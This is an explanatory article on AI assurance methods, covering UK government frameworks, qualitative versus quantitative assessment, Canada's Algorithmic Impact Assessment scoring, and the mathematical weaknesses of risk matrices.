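# AI assurance methods from qualitative assessment to quantitative testing, and when to use each

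## What is AI assurance, and what range of methods does it use?

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is trustworthy. The system might rank job applicants, support decisions on mortgages or answer questions in a chat window. Assurance began in accountancy, where independent firms check a company's figures for the people who rely on them, and later spread to fields such as cyber security and quality management. Governments, companies and researchers now apply the same idea to AI, using methods that range from structured discussion of possible harms to mathematical proof.

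The three verbs in the definition, "measure", "evaluate" and "communicate", appear in the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote for organisations new to the subject. Measuring means gathering information about how a system works, what effects it might have in different settings, and how its makers designed and managed it. This information can be qualitative, such as answers to a questionnaire, or quantitative, such as an error rate. Evaluating means assessing risks and impacts, for instance by comparing the findings with benchmarks in a technical standard or a regulator's guidance. Communicating means giving the result to the people who need it, in a report, a dashboard, a public statement or, in the longer term, a certificate.

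DSIT kept this definition in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), and added that developers of AI systems, organisations that deploy them and outside firms can all carry out assurance. It counted more than 524 companies in the UK market and valued the market at about £1.01 billion in 2024. In June 2026 the government launched an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium with BCS, the chartered institute for IT, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). In July 2026 it merged DSIT with the Department for Business and Trade, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026).

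Researchers define AI assurance differently. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish assurance from audit. They use "audit" to mean examining what a system produces, mostly after deployment, to determine where it fails to comply with rules and norms. Assurance also examines the process behind the system, continues throughout its life and aims to improve it. They treat audits as one major part of assurance but acknowledge that other writers use "audit" for the whole activity. In the UK documents, assurance is also broader than audit, with two types of audit among several methods.

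### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people hold towards something, and trustworthiness is whether the thing deserves it. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body that later became a directorate within DSIT, based its account of assurance on this difference. CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) describes two ways that trust and trustworthiness can fail to match. A hospital may rely on a faulty diagnostic system and put patients at risk, or it may make the less visible mistake of rejecting a sound system and losing its benefits. CDEI calls people's trust in a system that deserves it "justified trust", and the purpose of assurance is to bring that about.

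Organisations first need a reliable and consistent way to find out whether a system is trustworthy, which CDEI calls the information problem. They then need to convey the evidence to others at a level of detail those people can use, which is the communication problem. Buyers and members of the public can rarely solve either problem themselves, because they lack access to the system or the specialist knowledge to check its maker's claims, so an assurance provider does the checking for them. *Understanding the Assurance Ecosystem*, from the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) platform, quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that a society in which people can place trust needs ways to actively check one another's claims, and that most people find such checking hard.

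### The five elements of an assurance engagement

CDEI borrowed its model of how to organise this checking from accounting, the profession that it thought had laid out the requirements most clearly. Accountants call a single agreed piece of assurance work an engagement. Their international rules, in the IAASB's *Supplement to the Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance* (2022), require five elements: three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report with a conclusion. (The IAASB is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board.)

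A 2024 example from DSIT illustrates the three parties. A growing company has built and trained an AI system to sift candidates in a recruitment campaign, and it brings in an outside auditor to look for bias. The company is the responsible party because it answers for the system. The auditor is the practitioner, who gathers evidence and draws the conclusion. The intended user is whoever the report is for, perhaps the company's board, a regulator or the candidates. At least one user must be someone other than the responsible party. *The five elements*, a summary by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), adds that two of the three parties may belong to the same organisation, as when a board wants a check on operations that its managers run.

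The subject matter is what is being assured, here the sifting system's inputs and outputs. It must be identifiable, and the practitioner must be able to evaluate it consistently and collect evidence about it. Criteria are the benchmarks for that evaluation. DSIT attached great weight to them, stating that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". According to ICAEW, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and may be set by law or designed by the parties for a particular user. In the recruitment case, a criterion might be the largest acceptable gap in pass rates between groups of candidates. DSIT's guidance doesn't specify this figure, but it lists questions that standards can help to settle in a bias audit, including what "bias" means in the context and whether some bias is acceptable.

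Accountants often find that no suitable criterion exists for the whole subject of an engagement. The IAASB's rules then allow them to narrow the engagement to an aspect that does have suitable criteria, find other criteria, or offer a different service that is not called assurance. An auditor who cannot say whether a recruitment system is fair in every sense could therefore still report on its pass rates, but may need to state in the report that the wider question remains unanswered.

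Evidence must be sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (it is relevant and reliable). In DSIT's example, an auditor requests data and access to a company's systems, measures the outcomes of its sifting algorithm, and finds that the algorithm is more likely to pass candidates who live in a certain area. This could introduce bias, since home addresses may correlate with ethnicity, age or disability.

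Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, and the form of the conclusion depends on the level. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion on the matter itself, for example that the system meets the criteria. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states only whether they found anything suggesting that the information is materially wrong. Readers who mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance will overestimate how much assurance the conclusion gives.

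In DSIT's example, the auditor then helps the developers reduce the bias. The IAASB would class this advice as consulting, which can accompany an assurance engagement but is not part of it, whereas Kim and colleagues regard constructive work with stakeholders as a mark of assurance. The accounting rules also give a reason for caution, since they treat the practitioner's independence as a safeguard for the conclusion, and an auditor who has helped design a remedy is less independent when judging it.

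### The range as CDEI drew it in 2021

In 2021, CDEI published two ways of classifying assurance methods. One, published in April in *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), distinguishes compliance assurance from risk assurance. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing standard and depends on independent third parties. Risk assurance asks an open-ended question about how a system works and what harm it might do. It depends on the judgement of whoever conducts it, so outside expertise can help but independence is not essential. CDEI thought that people often confused the two. Some wanted impact assessments to establish compliance, which made the assessments complex and burdensome. Others expected audits to answer broad questions better suited to an open-ended assessment.

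In December 2021 CDEI arranged the methods on a spectrum, with impact assessment at one end and formal verification at the other. Impact assessment deals with potential future harms, which nobody can yet observe and people may describe in different ways, so it requires expertise and subjective judgement. CDEI argued that a standard procedure can still discipline that judgement, because an outsider can check whether an organisation followed the procedure and put measures in place against the harms it identified. Formal verification uses mathematical proof and suits subject matter that an assessor can measure objectively and with a high degree of certainty. CDEI considered it ineffective for anything ambiguous, subjective or uncertain. It gave the example of fairness, saying that nobody can formally guarantee that an AI system's outputs are fair.

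This arrangement is based on four contrasts that CDEI set out in a companion guide, which the TEA platform summarises: a subject matter may be unobservable or observable, subjective or objective, ambiguous or explicit, and uncertain or certain. A kettle falls largely on the measurable side of all four. An AI system raises questions about accuracy, robustness, bias and explainability, which do not all fall in the same place. One objection to arranging methods along a single line is that a question can be explicit but still uncertain.

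### The methods in order

CDEI listed nine methods between the two ends, counting the ends themselves. (UK documents call them "mechanisms" or "techniques".)

An impact assessment anticipates a system's wider effects on people, rights or the environment before anyone uses it. CDEI's example was the Canadian government's mandatory questionnaire for departments that automate decisions. At the time, it had 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation, and the resulting score set the system's impact level. An impact evaluation has similar origins in public policy and social science, but it examines the effects a system has had once in use. A risk assessment identifies what could go wrong, how likely it is and how serious it would be. CDEI focused mainly on risks to the business, such as damage to its reputation, while DSIT's 2024 version also covers bias, privacy and malicious use. In DSIT's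 example, an online education platform collects staff concerns through workshops and questionnaires, and its internal auditors then try to quantify the risks.

A bias audit checks a system's inputs and outputs for unfair differences between groups. The idea comes from discrimination research, in which experimenters send employers two equally good CVs under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds and compare the replies. A compliance audit checks whether an organisation follows its own policies, outside rules or the law. It may concentrate on management processes or be an inspection by a regulator. The non-profit ForHumanity, which CDEI cites, wants the rules in such an audit to be measurable, unambiguous and binary, so that an organisation either complies or does not.

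Certification is an independent body's statement that a product, service, organisation or person has met set requirements. Conformity assessment shows that a product, process or system meets specified requirements, usually before it goes on sale, and can include testing, inspection and certification. Accreditation assesses whether the organisations that test, inspect and certify are competent to do so. In the UK, a national body called UKAS carries it out.

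A performance test runs a system on chosen cases and scores it against a metric and a benchmark that the testers set beforehand, such as the share of X-ray images it must classify correctly. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has run. DSIT gives the example of a bank that hires consultants to verify an updated model for assessing mortgage applications before it goes into service.

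This order largely keeps CDEI's April 2021 division between risk assurance and compliance assurance. Impact assessment, impact evaluation and bias audit, which CDEI had classed as risk assurance, come in the first half of the range, and compliance audit, certification and formal verification come in the second. The December list drops accreditation from compliance assurance and ongoing testing from risk assurance. Ongoing testing included red teaming, a practice from defence in which people play the adversary and try to make a system or plan fail.

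### The 2024 restatement and the lifecycle

CDEI had named a method for each end of the range. In February 2024, DSIT instead described the range in terms of qualitative and quantitative assessments. It said qualitative assessments suit matters that are highly uncertain, ambiguous and subjective, such as a system's potential risks and effects on society. Quantitative assessments suit matters that people can measure objectively and with little doubt about the result, for example a system's score on a chosen metric or its conformity with a given legal requirement.

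DSIT also gave a shorter list of methods, a sample of six: risk assessment, impact assessment, bias audit, compliance audit, conformity assessment and formal verification. It treated performance testing and certification as possible parts of conformity assessment instead of listing them separately, and it left out impact evaluation. DSIT emphasised combining methods more than CDEI had. It said that no single method would be enough, and that an organisation could rely on a smaller selection for a low-risk use but should adopt a more robust combination for a high-risk one.

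It also specified that the methods can apply to the training data, the model trained on it, the whole system that people use, or the broader setting. In DSIT's example, GPT-4 is a model and ChatGPT is a system built on it. The broader setting includes the organisation's decision processes, the effects on individuals and groups, and the division of liability between users and organisations. Even if a model gets a favourable result, the system and its setting still need to be examined.

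The timing of a check matters as well as its object. DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a collection of case studies, divides a system's life into seven stages:

- scoping, when an organisation works out what the system is for and whether to build or buy it
- data gathering and preparation ("data preparation" for short)
- modelling and design, when the team chooses the kind of model and plans the system around it
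- development, when the team builds the system and gets it ready for use
- deployment, when the organisation introduces it into real work
- live operation and monitoring ("live operation")
- retirement, when the organisation takes it out of service.

DSIT also matched methods to these stages in a table and recommended assurance at every stage, from the first decision about a system's purpose to its withdrawal.

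## What decides whether a question needs judgement or measurement?

One AI system can raise some questions that an assessor can settle by measuring and others that need judgement. An employer that screens CVs with an AI tool may want to know how often the tool makes mistakes, whether it treats applicants fairly, and whether it affects who bothers to apply. Four tests help to sort such questions:

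- Definition: is the property clear enough that two assessors would agree on whether the tool has it?
- Threshold: is there an accepted figure that separates a good result from a bad one?
- Timing: can anyone observe the outcomes before the decision is due?
- Representativeness: do the observed cases resemble real use?

The question must be defined first because the other tests depend on its definition. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) wants its assessors to define every question they try to answer. If they cannot, their uncertainty about the answer is "literally unquantifiable", according to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*. Even when a question is clearly defined, assessors may be unable to quantify their uncertainty because they lack the evidence to judge how large a source of doubt is.

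Without a threshold, an assessor can report an error rate of 6% but cannot say whether the tool passed. In *Assessing AI*, a survey of audit methods for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, Bogen (2025) recommends that evaluators set the range of acceptable results before they run a test. She also warns that a commonly used threshold may not be meaningful. It also matters who accepts the threshold. Stirling, Hayes and Delborne (2018), writing about genetically engineered organisms in *Towards inclusive social appraisal*, argue that the affected public must help to decide what an assessment should protect, because that choice determines what assessors measure and which results count as acceptable.

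With new technology, there are often too few data to measure risk. Stirling and colleagues point out that assessors cannot calculate risk from past records, as an insurer would, when a product has little history or the harm is very rare. Even plentiful data can be unrepresentative. According to Bogen, measurements of a model on its own are often only weakly related to its effects in use, where people and institutions respond to its outputs.

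### Three questions about a CV-screening tool

The error rate comes closest to passing all four tests. Suppose an "error" means rejecting a CV that meets the job's written requirements, or passing one that doesn't. Two recruiters could mark the same CVs and mostly agree, and the employer could set a maximum rate and run the tool on last year's applications before anyone relied on it. The weak point is representativeness, since results for last year's office job applicants may not hold for this year's warehouse job applicants. If an "error" instead means turning away someone who would have done the job well, the employer cannot observe most of the errors, because it never sees the rejected candidates at work.

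Fairness is partly measurable. US assessors often calculate an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group that does best. If a tool passed 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio would be 0.8, which just meets the 80% level that US employment tests generally use. An employer with the right data could calculate this before launch. But definitions of fairness conflict, so someone has to judge whether the ratio is the right measure, and two competent assessors could agree on the ratio but disagree about whether the tool is fair.

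Before launch, a hiring tool's effect on who applies fails most of the tests for measurement. Counting applicants isn't enough, because the effect is the difference between the people who apply with the tool and those who would have applied without it, and nobody has a list of the second group. There is also no accepted threshold and no outcome to observe. Old CVs don't help because they come only from people who applied. The employer can interview potential applicants and make a judgement. After launch, it could compare similar vacancies with and without the tool, and use that measurement to decide whether to keep using it.

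### Stirling's four states of incomplete knowledge

These questions are hard to answer by measurement for different reasons, which call for different kinds of judgement. Conventional risk assessment multiplies the size of each possible outcome by its probability. In *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016), Andy Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, separates these reasons into four states, according to how well assessors know the size and the probability. The table matches the states with methods he recommends and applies them to the CV tool.

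| State | What assessors know | Suitable methods | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Both outcomes and probabilities | Statistics and conventional risk assessment | Errors on a familiar type of CV |
| Uncertainty | The outcomes, but not their probabilities | Scenarios, sensitivity analysis, rules such as minimising regret | Errors if the tool's users or applicants change |
| Ambiguity | People disagree about how to describe or value the outcomes | Multicriteria mapping, workshops, other forms of deliberation | Whether the tool is fair |
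| Ignorance | Neither the outcomes nor the probabilities in full | Reversible steps, flexible commitments, a variety of approaches | A harm that nobody has thought of |

Sensitivity analysis means changing the assumptions to see how much the result changes. To minimise regret, a decision-maker picks the option that would be closest to the best choice if events went badly. In multicriteria mapping, participants score and weight the options, and the analyst shows how each person's framing of the problem affects the ranking. In *Keep it complex* (2010), Stirling describes using this method with colleagues in 1999 to compare the views of leading science advisers on genetically modified crops. Civil servants told him such results would be no use in making policy, but the minister responsible welcomed having the alternatives laid out.

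Ambiguity can remain after every outcome is known. An employer could have complete figures for last year's recruitment and still disagree with rejected applicants about whether it was fair. Stirling, in *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, says that formal risk calculation leaves out fairness entirely. Ignorance is a different problem, in which an outcome is missing from the assessment rather than given the wrong probability. For example, chemicals that people once thought harmless turned out to damage the ozone layer, which assessors had not considered as a possible outcome.

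Stirling's main worry is that experts treat all four states as risk. His best evidence comes from nuclear power, where regulators for many years used models that put the average rate of large radioactive releases at less than one per million reactor-years. After Chernobyl and three meltdowns at Fukushima, Stirling put the observed rate at more than one per 4,000 reactor-years. The Fukushima meltdowns had a common cause, and counting them as one accident would halve the observed rate, but it would still be more than 100 times the calculated one. Stirling also compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave tiny ranges of uncertainty or none, yet their results differed so widely that they could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

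Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, object to the distinction between risk and uncertainty. They hold that an assessor can always state a subjective probability, and that doing so is the only coherent way to compare options whose outcomes are uncertain. Stirling and colleagues reply that there may be no firm basis for any particular number, and that giving a single one would then mean pretending to know more than the assessor does. The Bayesian position is good advice for making decisions, since an employer has to act on some view of the odds, and later observations can test an expert's forecasts. But a number based on experts' beliefs is still a judgement. It also does not remove ambiguity, because people must agree on what "unfair" means before they can give a probability that the tool will be unfair.

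### What a single line merges

CDEI labelled the ends of its December 2021 range "More ambiguous, unknown" and "More explicit, certain". In Stirling's terms, each label combines two different things, so some questions have no obvious place on the range. For example, next year's error rate is explicit but uncertain, and the fairness of last year's recruitment is ambiguous even if all the facts are known.

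The line also combines the kind of evidence, how open the question is, and who asks it. CDEI's earlier distinction between compliance assurance and risk assurance was mainly about how open the question is, but CDEI linked this to who asks by requiring independent assessors only for compliance assurance.

In open-ended work, the organisation must judge how much evidence is enough, which CDEI thought easier for large organisations with dedicated staff. In compliance work, outside assessors and standards bodies decide this, which gives more consistent results but takes less account of context. CDEI therefore suggested using compliance methods for basic quality and safety issues that recur in many settings, and impact assessments for issues specific to one. This division is sensible, but compliance work doesn't have to be independent, since a company can check its own work against a standard,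 and outsiders can also ask open questions.

In CDT's 2025 scheme, Bogen argues that people often conflate the scope of an inquiry with the independence of whoever conducts it, and she gives each its own axis. She divides scope into four broad categories. An exploratory inquiry looks for harms without a fixed list, for instance by interviewing people a system may affect. A structured inquiry works through a set list, such as the rights in a human rights declaration. A focused inquiry examines one harm in depth or checks an organisation against a procedural requirement. A specific inquiry applies a defined metric, benchmark or rule.

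An assessment is more independent when the organisation being assessed has less control over the questions and the publication of the answers. Bogen's *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* gives two contrasting examples. New York City requires automated hiring tools to undergo independent audits that measure a set bias metric, so these audits are specific and have moderate to high independence. They allow comparisons between organisations but are poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination. When a company's own staff probe a model for unexpected problems before release, the inquiry is broad and has low independence, but the staff may find problems in time to fix them.

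Hiring an outside auditor does not guarantee that an audit is independent. Bogen compares two audits of companies that sell AI hiring tools. HireVue hired an auditing firm, then released the report only to readers who accepted a legal agreement. The report did not state how much influence HireVue had over the wording. Pymetrics worked with university researchers, who published their contract, audit protocol and budget. Pymetrics paid through a research grant before the results arrived, and the contract barred the company from changing the findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised the researchers for an apparent conflict of interest.

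CDT's scheme would need a third axis to show whether evidence is qualitative or quantitative. Bogen notes that even a specific inquiry can be qualitative, for example when an assessor checks whether there is enough evidence to support a company's claim.

### Methods that do not fit the line

Red teaming is often open-ended but can produce numbers. CDEI left it off the December 2021 line. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) lists red teaming with audits, conformity assessments and impact assessments as a practice that may count as assurance, so it is hard to explain the omission by saying that red teaming is not assurance.

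Whether red teaming is closer to qualitative assessment or quantitative testing depends on its purpose. According to Bogen, red teaming to discover unforeseen harms needs a wide range of testers who are free to choose their approach, whereas red teaming to check a safeguard may need specialists, precise definitions and a fixed protocol. One exercise can serve both purposes, as when OpenAI asked the red teamers of its GPT-4o model to explore new risks and to stress-test its protections against known ones. Testers can count their successful attacks in either case, but if they chose their attacks freely, the count depends on their skill and persistence, so it is not a representative estimate of how often ordinary users will meet the problem.

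Conformity assessment has the opposite combination. Its question is closed, and CDEI placed the method near the "explicit, certain" end, but under the European Union's AI Act much of the work is examining documents and procedures. Providers of high-risk systems must show that they have arrangements for risk management, data governance and human oversight. Bogen describes even the Act's checks on accuracy and robustness as checks on process. An assessor can easily establish that technical records exist, but has to judge whether they are sufficient.

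Some legal requirements can be measured directly, such as a duty to publish an audit by a certain date, but others need interpretation before they can be measured. The UK government in 2024 classed conformity with a legal requirement as objectively measurable, which is true only of the first kind. Bogen describes a dispute between the US lending company Upstart and the monitor reviewing whether its lending was fair. They were trying to establish whether there was a viable model that was as accurate as the baseline model but disadvantaged some groups less. Both sides could do the calculations, but they reached an impasse over "the appropriate and legally required methodology", specifically over how to allow for statistical uncertainty.

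### The case for keeping the line

A single line is still useful because it prompts an organisation to ask early whether there is anything definite to measure. This guards against two expensive mistakes: demanding a mathematical guarantee of something as contested as fairness, and holding workshops about an error rate that a test could establish. One line may also be easier for newcomers to use than a grid with three axes. The UK government advises combining methods, which implies that it did not expect one point on the line to be enough for a whole system.

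The features that the line merges also tend to change together. Bogen observes that inquiries may narrow as a type of system becomes more familiar and its risks clearer, although she warns against adopting a metric too soon. For instance, interviews might reveal that people with gaps in their employment expect a CV tool to reject them and so don't apply. The employer could then count how many people open the application form and abandon it. In a case like this, the line describes how a question develops from an open concern into a measurable one.

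Stirling's scheme is open to a similar objection, since he acknowledges that his four states usually occur together. He calls it a heuristic, meaning an aid to thinking, rather than a taxonomy. He also sees a role for measurement, accepting that risk methods can suit consumer products in normal use, road and airline safety statistics, and familiar diseases.

The line works best when an organisation places individual questions on it instead of whole methods or systems. The employer could then put its CV tool's error rate near the measurable end. For fairness, it could debate which definition to use and calculate a ratio, and it could start with interviews to explore who might stop applying. It would have to decide separately who should ask each question. Bogen points out that outsiders are freer to raise concerns but often lack the access to investigate them in depth.

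## How do risk and impact assessments work, and how reliable are their scores?

Organisations use risk and impact assessments for questions about an AI system that they cannot settle by measurement before it goes into use. Many assessments turn the assessors' judgements into a score, which may determine how much further checking the system gets. The score can look as exact as a measured error rate even though it is calculated from opinions, so its users need to know how reliable it is.

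### From description to publication

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of assessment methods, found no standard process or agreed vocabulary. Most methods still shared five components: identifying risks, ranking them, planning mitigations, monitoring, and communicating the results. People often use "risk assessment" and "impact assessment" interchangeably, although an impact assessment may also cover benefits.

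Suppose a government department wants a tool that approves simple housing benefit applications and sends the rest to an officer. The assessors start by describing which decision the tool makes or supports, what data it takes in, and what staff do with its output. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) recommends an assessment team that includes data, security and legal specialists, people who know the service, and end users.

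Next, the team works out who the tool could affect. A wrong refusal affects applicants, their families and their landlords, and the tool also changes the work of benefits staff. Some applicants, such as those with irregular incomes or those who cannot use an online form, may face particular problems.

Teams usually list possible harms in a workshop or with a questionnaire. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes prompts based on scenarios such as the best and worst outcomes, system failure and deliberate misuse. The UK toolkit has questions in nine categories, including fairness, security, finance and people's ability to contest a decision. It advises teams to identify as many scenarios as they can, however unlikely they seem.

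Harm ratings depend heavily on who assigns them. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls this step subjective because a risk's priority depends on who would suffer it and how they would experience it. A manager might worry most about fraud, while an applicant might worry most about waiting three months for a correction.

For each serious harm, the team chooses whether to avoid the risk by dropping the feature or the whole project, reduce it, pass some of it to a third party, or accept it. According to the UK toolkit, teams often forget to plan how they would respond quickly if the harm occurred. The organisation may then publish the assessment, and should revise it as the system changes. Because people can disagree about how large a change requires a revision, many methods also set a fixed date for revising it.

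### How Canada calculates a score

Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is one of the most fully specified examples. Federal departments must complete this questionnaire for automated systems that make or support decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. The May 2026 version contains 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees how departments are run, has lengthened it considerably since 2021.

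Many questions have yes-or-no answers, such as whether the algorithm is a trade secret or will keep learning in use, but others require a rating. According to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), officials rate a decision's possible effects on rights, health and economic interests from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and explain each choice in writing. They also rate how long the effects could last and whether they are reversible.

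Each answer to a risk question adds points to a raw impact score. The table shows the maximum score for each area and invented scores for the housing benefit tool.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Housing benefit tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 26 |
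| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The mitigation questions are scored separately out of 77 points, with 10 for consultation and 67 for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. If a project earns at least 80% of these points, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.

The housing benefit tool has 90 of 169 points, or 53%. Suppose the department earns 61 mitigation points, which is 79% of the mitigation maximum. It gets no deduction, and the tool falls into Level III, "high impact". With one more mitigation point, the department would reach 80.5% and could deduct 15% from the tool's score. The score would fall to 76.5, or 45% of the 169 points, and the tool would drop to Level II, "moderate impact".

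The level determines what the department must do next. The table gives the main differences from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft that preceded the June 2025 amendments.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Outside experts who review the system | Who can make the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
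| I | 0–25% | None | The system | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | At least one | The system | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | At least one | A human | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two | A human | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At Level II and above, departments must also analyse how the project might affect different population groups, and give a detailed explanation to anyone whose application they refuse. In the example, one mitigation point determines whether an official has to make the final decision on each housing benefit claim.

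Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when they check that the answers describe the system they built. They publish the second version. After launch, they must review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or fall into Level III or IV.

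### What the Canadian score can miss

Any cut-off treats some similar projects differently, but the mitigation rule adds an unusually sharp one. Projects with 0 to 61 mitigation points get no deduction, while those with 62 to 77 all get the same deduction. For projects with roughly 87 to 99 raw points, this threshold determines whether they are rated Level II or Level III.

Adding up the areas also means that a simple tool with grave consequences can score below a complicated one with milder consequences. In an extreme case, a project could score the maximum for both impact and decision and nothing anywhere else, though a real project would pick up some points for its data and algorithm. It would have 60 points, or 36% of the possible total, which would put it in Level II even if officials had rated its effects as very severe and irreversible. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive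 on Automated Decision-Making* describes irreversible and perpetual impacts as typical of Level IV.

The weights are a matter of judgement. Officials set the points for each question by considering its significance relative to the others, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit research group. Officials have also changed the weights. In an earlier version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gave no points for the "system" area, which now accounts for up to 17, and the maximum raw score was 126. Readers therefore cannot compare raw scores from different years.

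Missing knowledge can lower the score too. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells officials who do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it can understate risk on risk questions, where an official who has not found out whether a harm is possible records the same points as one who has ruled it out. The 2025 wording lets officials answer "unsure" on whether training data are biased or unrepresentative and asks them to explain, so readers can at least see the gap.

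The greatest weakness may be that departments rate their own projects, which outside review is meant to correct for. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers first check the answers against the evidence and confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should pause the review until the department has addressed them. The department chooses the reviewers, but it should choose people from outside the department and must address any conflict of interest, which can include payment for the review.

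However, only projects at Level II or above need a review. A department that underrates a project enough to put it in Level I also removes the check most likely to find the mistake. A few points can change a project's level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* put a machine-learning system for employment insurance work in Level I, with 30 raw points and 29 for mitigation. The raw score was 24% of the maximum of 126, and three more points would have moved the system to Level II. Nothing suggests that the officials scored it wrongly, but the rules did not require an outside expert to review it.

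There is much less evidence on the quality of completed assessments than guidance on how to complete them. The World Privacy Forum warns that people can misuse or misread the measurements in such tools, leaving a gap between what they want a tool to do and what it does. The Secretariat wrote a guide for departments to "improve the consistency and quality of questionnaire responses", according to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, which suggests that it also sees room for improvement. Consistency could be tested directly by having several teams score the same system independently and checking how often they arrive at the same level.

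The assessment is still worth doing. Some duties, including legal consultation, testing and monitoring, apply at every level, so even a project that scores too low gets some scrutiny. Publication also gives journalists, researchers and applicants a written account to dispute. The score is most useful for sorting projects by how much attention they need, and a department whose project falls just below a cut-off would do well to meet the requirements of the level above.

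### Wider participation and an international standard

One response to the problem of self-rating is to involve the people a system would affect. In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute designed a process for England's National Health Service to use with developers seeking access to a planned collection of medical images. A developer would first write down its project's possible benefits and harms, including how the project might go wrong. It would then present the project at a workshop to a panel of patients, doctors and nurses, who would discuss the harms and how much they mattered. The developer would revise its assessment in response and submit it to the committee that decides on access to the data. The assessment would then be published and later revised.

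The Canadian questionnaire gives points for consultation, but the project team still chooses the ratings. In the NHS process, outsiders help decide what counts as a serious harm. They also have some leverage because the developer has not yet received the data it wants. The process takes longer than a questionnaire. Two panels might reasonably reach different conclusions, so it is better suited to finding and discussing harms than to producing a comparable score.

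Organisations without a government questionnaire to follow can use ISO/IEC 42005, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in May 2025. It gives guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who should be responsible, and what to record about the system, its data, the setting, the people affected, the benefits and harms, and foreseeable misuse. Organisations set their own scales for rating impacts and their own thresholds for sensitive uses, so two companies can follow the standard and rate the same system differently. The standard contains guidance rather than requirements, so an organisation's claim to follow it does not show that its system met a fixed test.

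### Why risk matrices can rank harms wrongly

Outside Canada's scheme, teams often score each harm on a grid of likelihood by severity, known as a risk matrix. In the *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, a team rates each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two scores. The likelihood scores correspond to probabilities of under 5%, 5–20%, 20–50%, 50–80% and over 80%. The impact scores range from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

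These probability bands are an improvement on words alone, since two people can mean very different things by "unlikely". Multiplying the scores is harder to defend. An almost certain but negligible harm scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a catastrophe with a 4% probability also scores 1 × 5 = 5, though few people would treat the two as equal. The 1 to 5 impact scores rank harms by severity, but they don't show that a catastrophic impact is exactly five times as bad as a negligible one.

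Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, made the mathematical case against such grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He first argues that sorting continuous quantities into a few boxes loses information, because very different risks can share a box and nearly identical ones can fall on either side of a line. He calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

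For example, suppose the department assessing the housing benefit tool gives an impact score of 3 to any loss between £100,000 and £1 million, and considers two risks.

| Risk | Probability | Loss if it happens | Grid score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters learn how to get false claims approved | 19% | £900,000 | 2 × 3 = 6 | £171,000 |
| The tool fails in a busy month and staff work overtime | 21% | £110,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | £23,100 |

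The grid ranks the failure above fraud, although the expected loss from fraud is more than seven times as large. This happens because the two probabilities are almost equal but fall on opposite sides of the 20% line, and the two losses fall in the same band despite differing by a factor of eight. A department that spent its budget in order of score would start with the wrong problem.

Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than a random ranking when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, which is a common pattern. For example, a simple matrix might score probability and severity from 0 to 1 and rate a hazard "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if one is above. If the two values for every hazard add up to 0.75, a hazard with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is "medium", and its expected harm is 0.09. One with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35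 is "low", but its expected harm is 0.14. Every "low" hazard in this example has a higher expected harm than every "medium" one, so a random ranking would be better.

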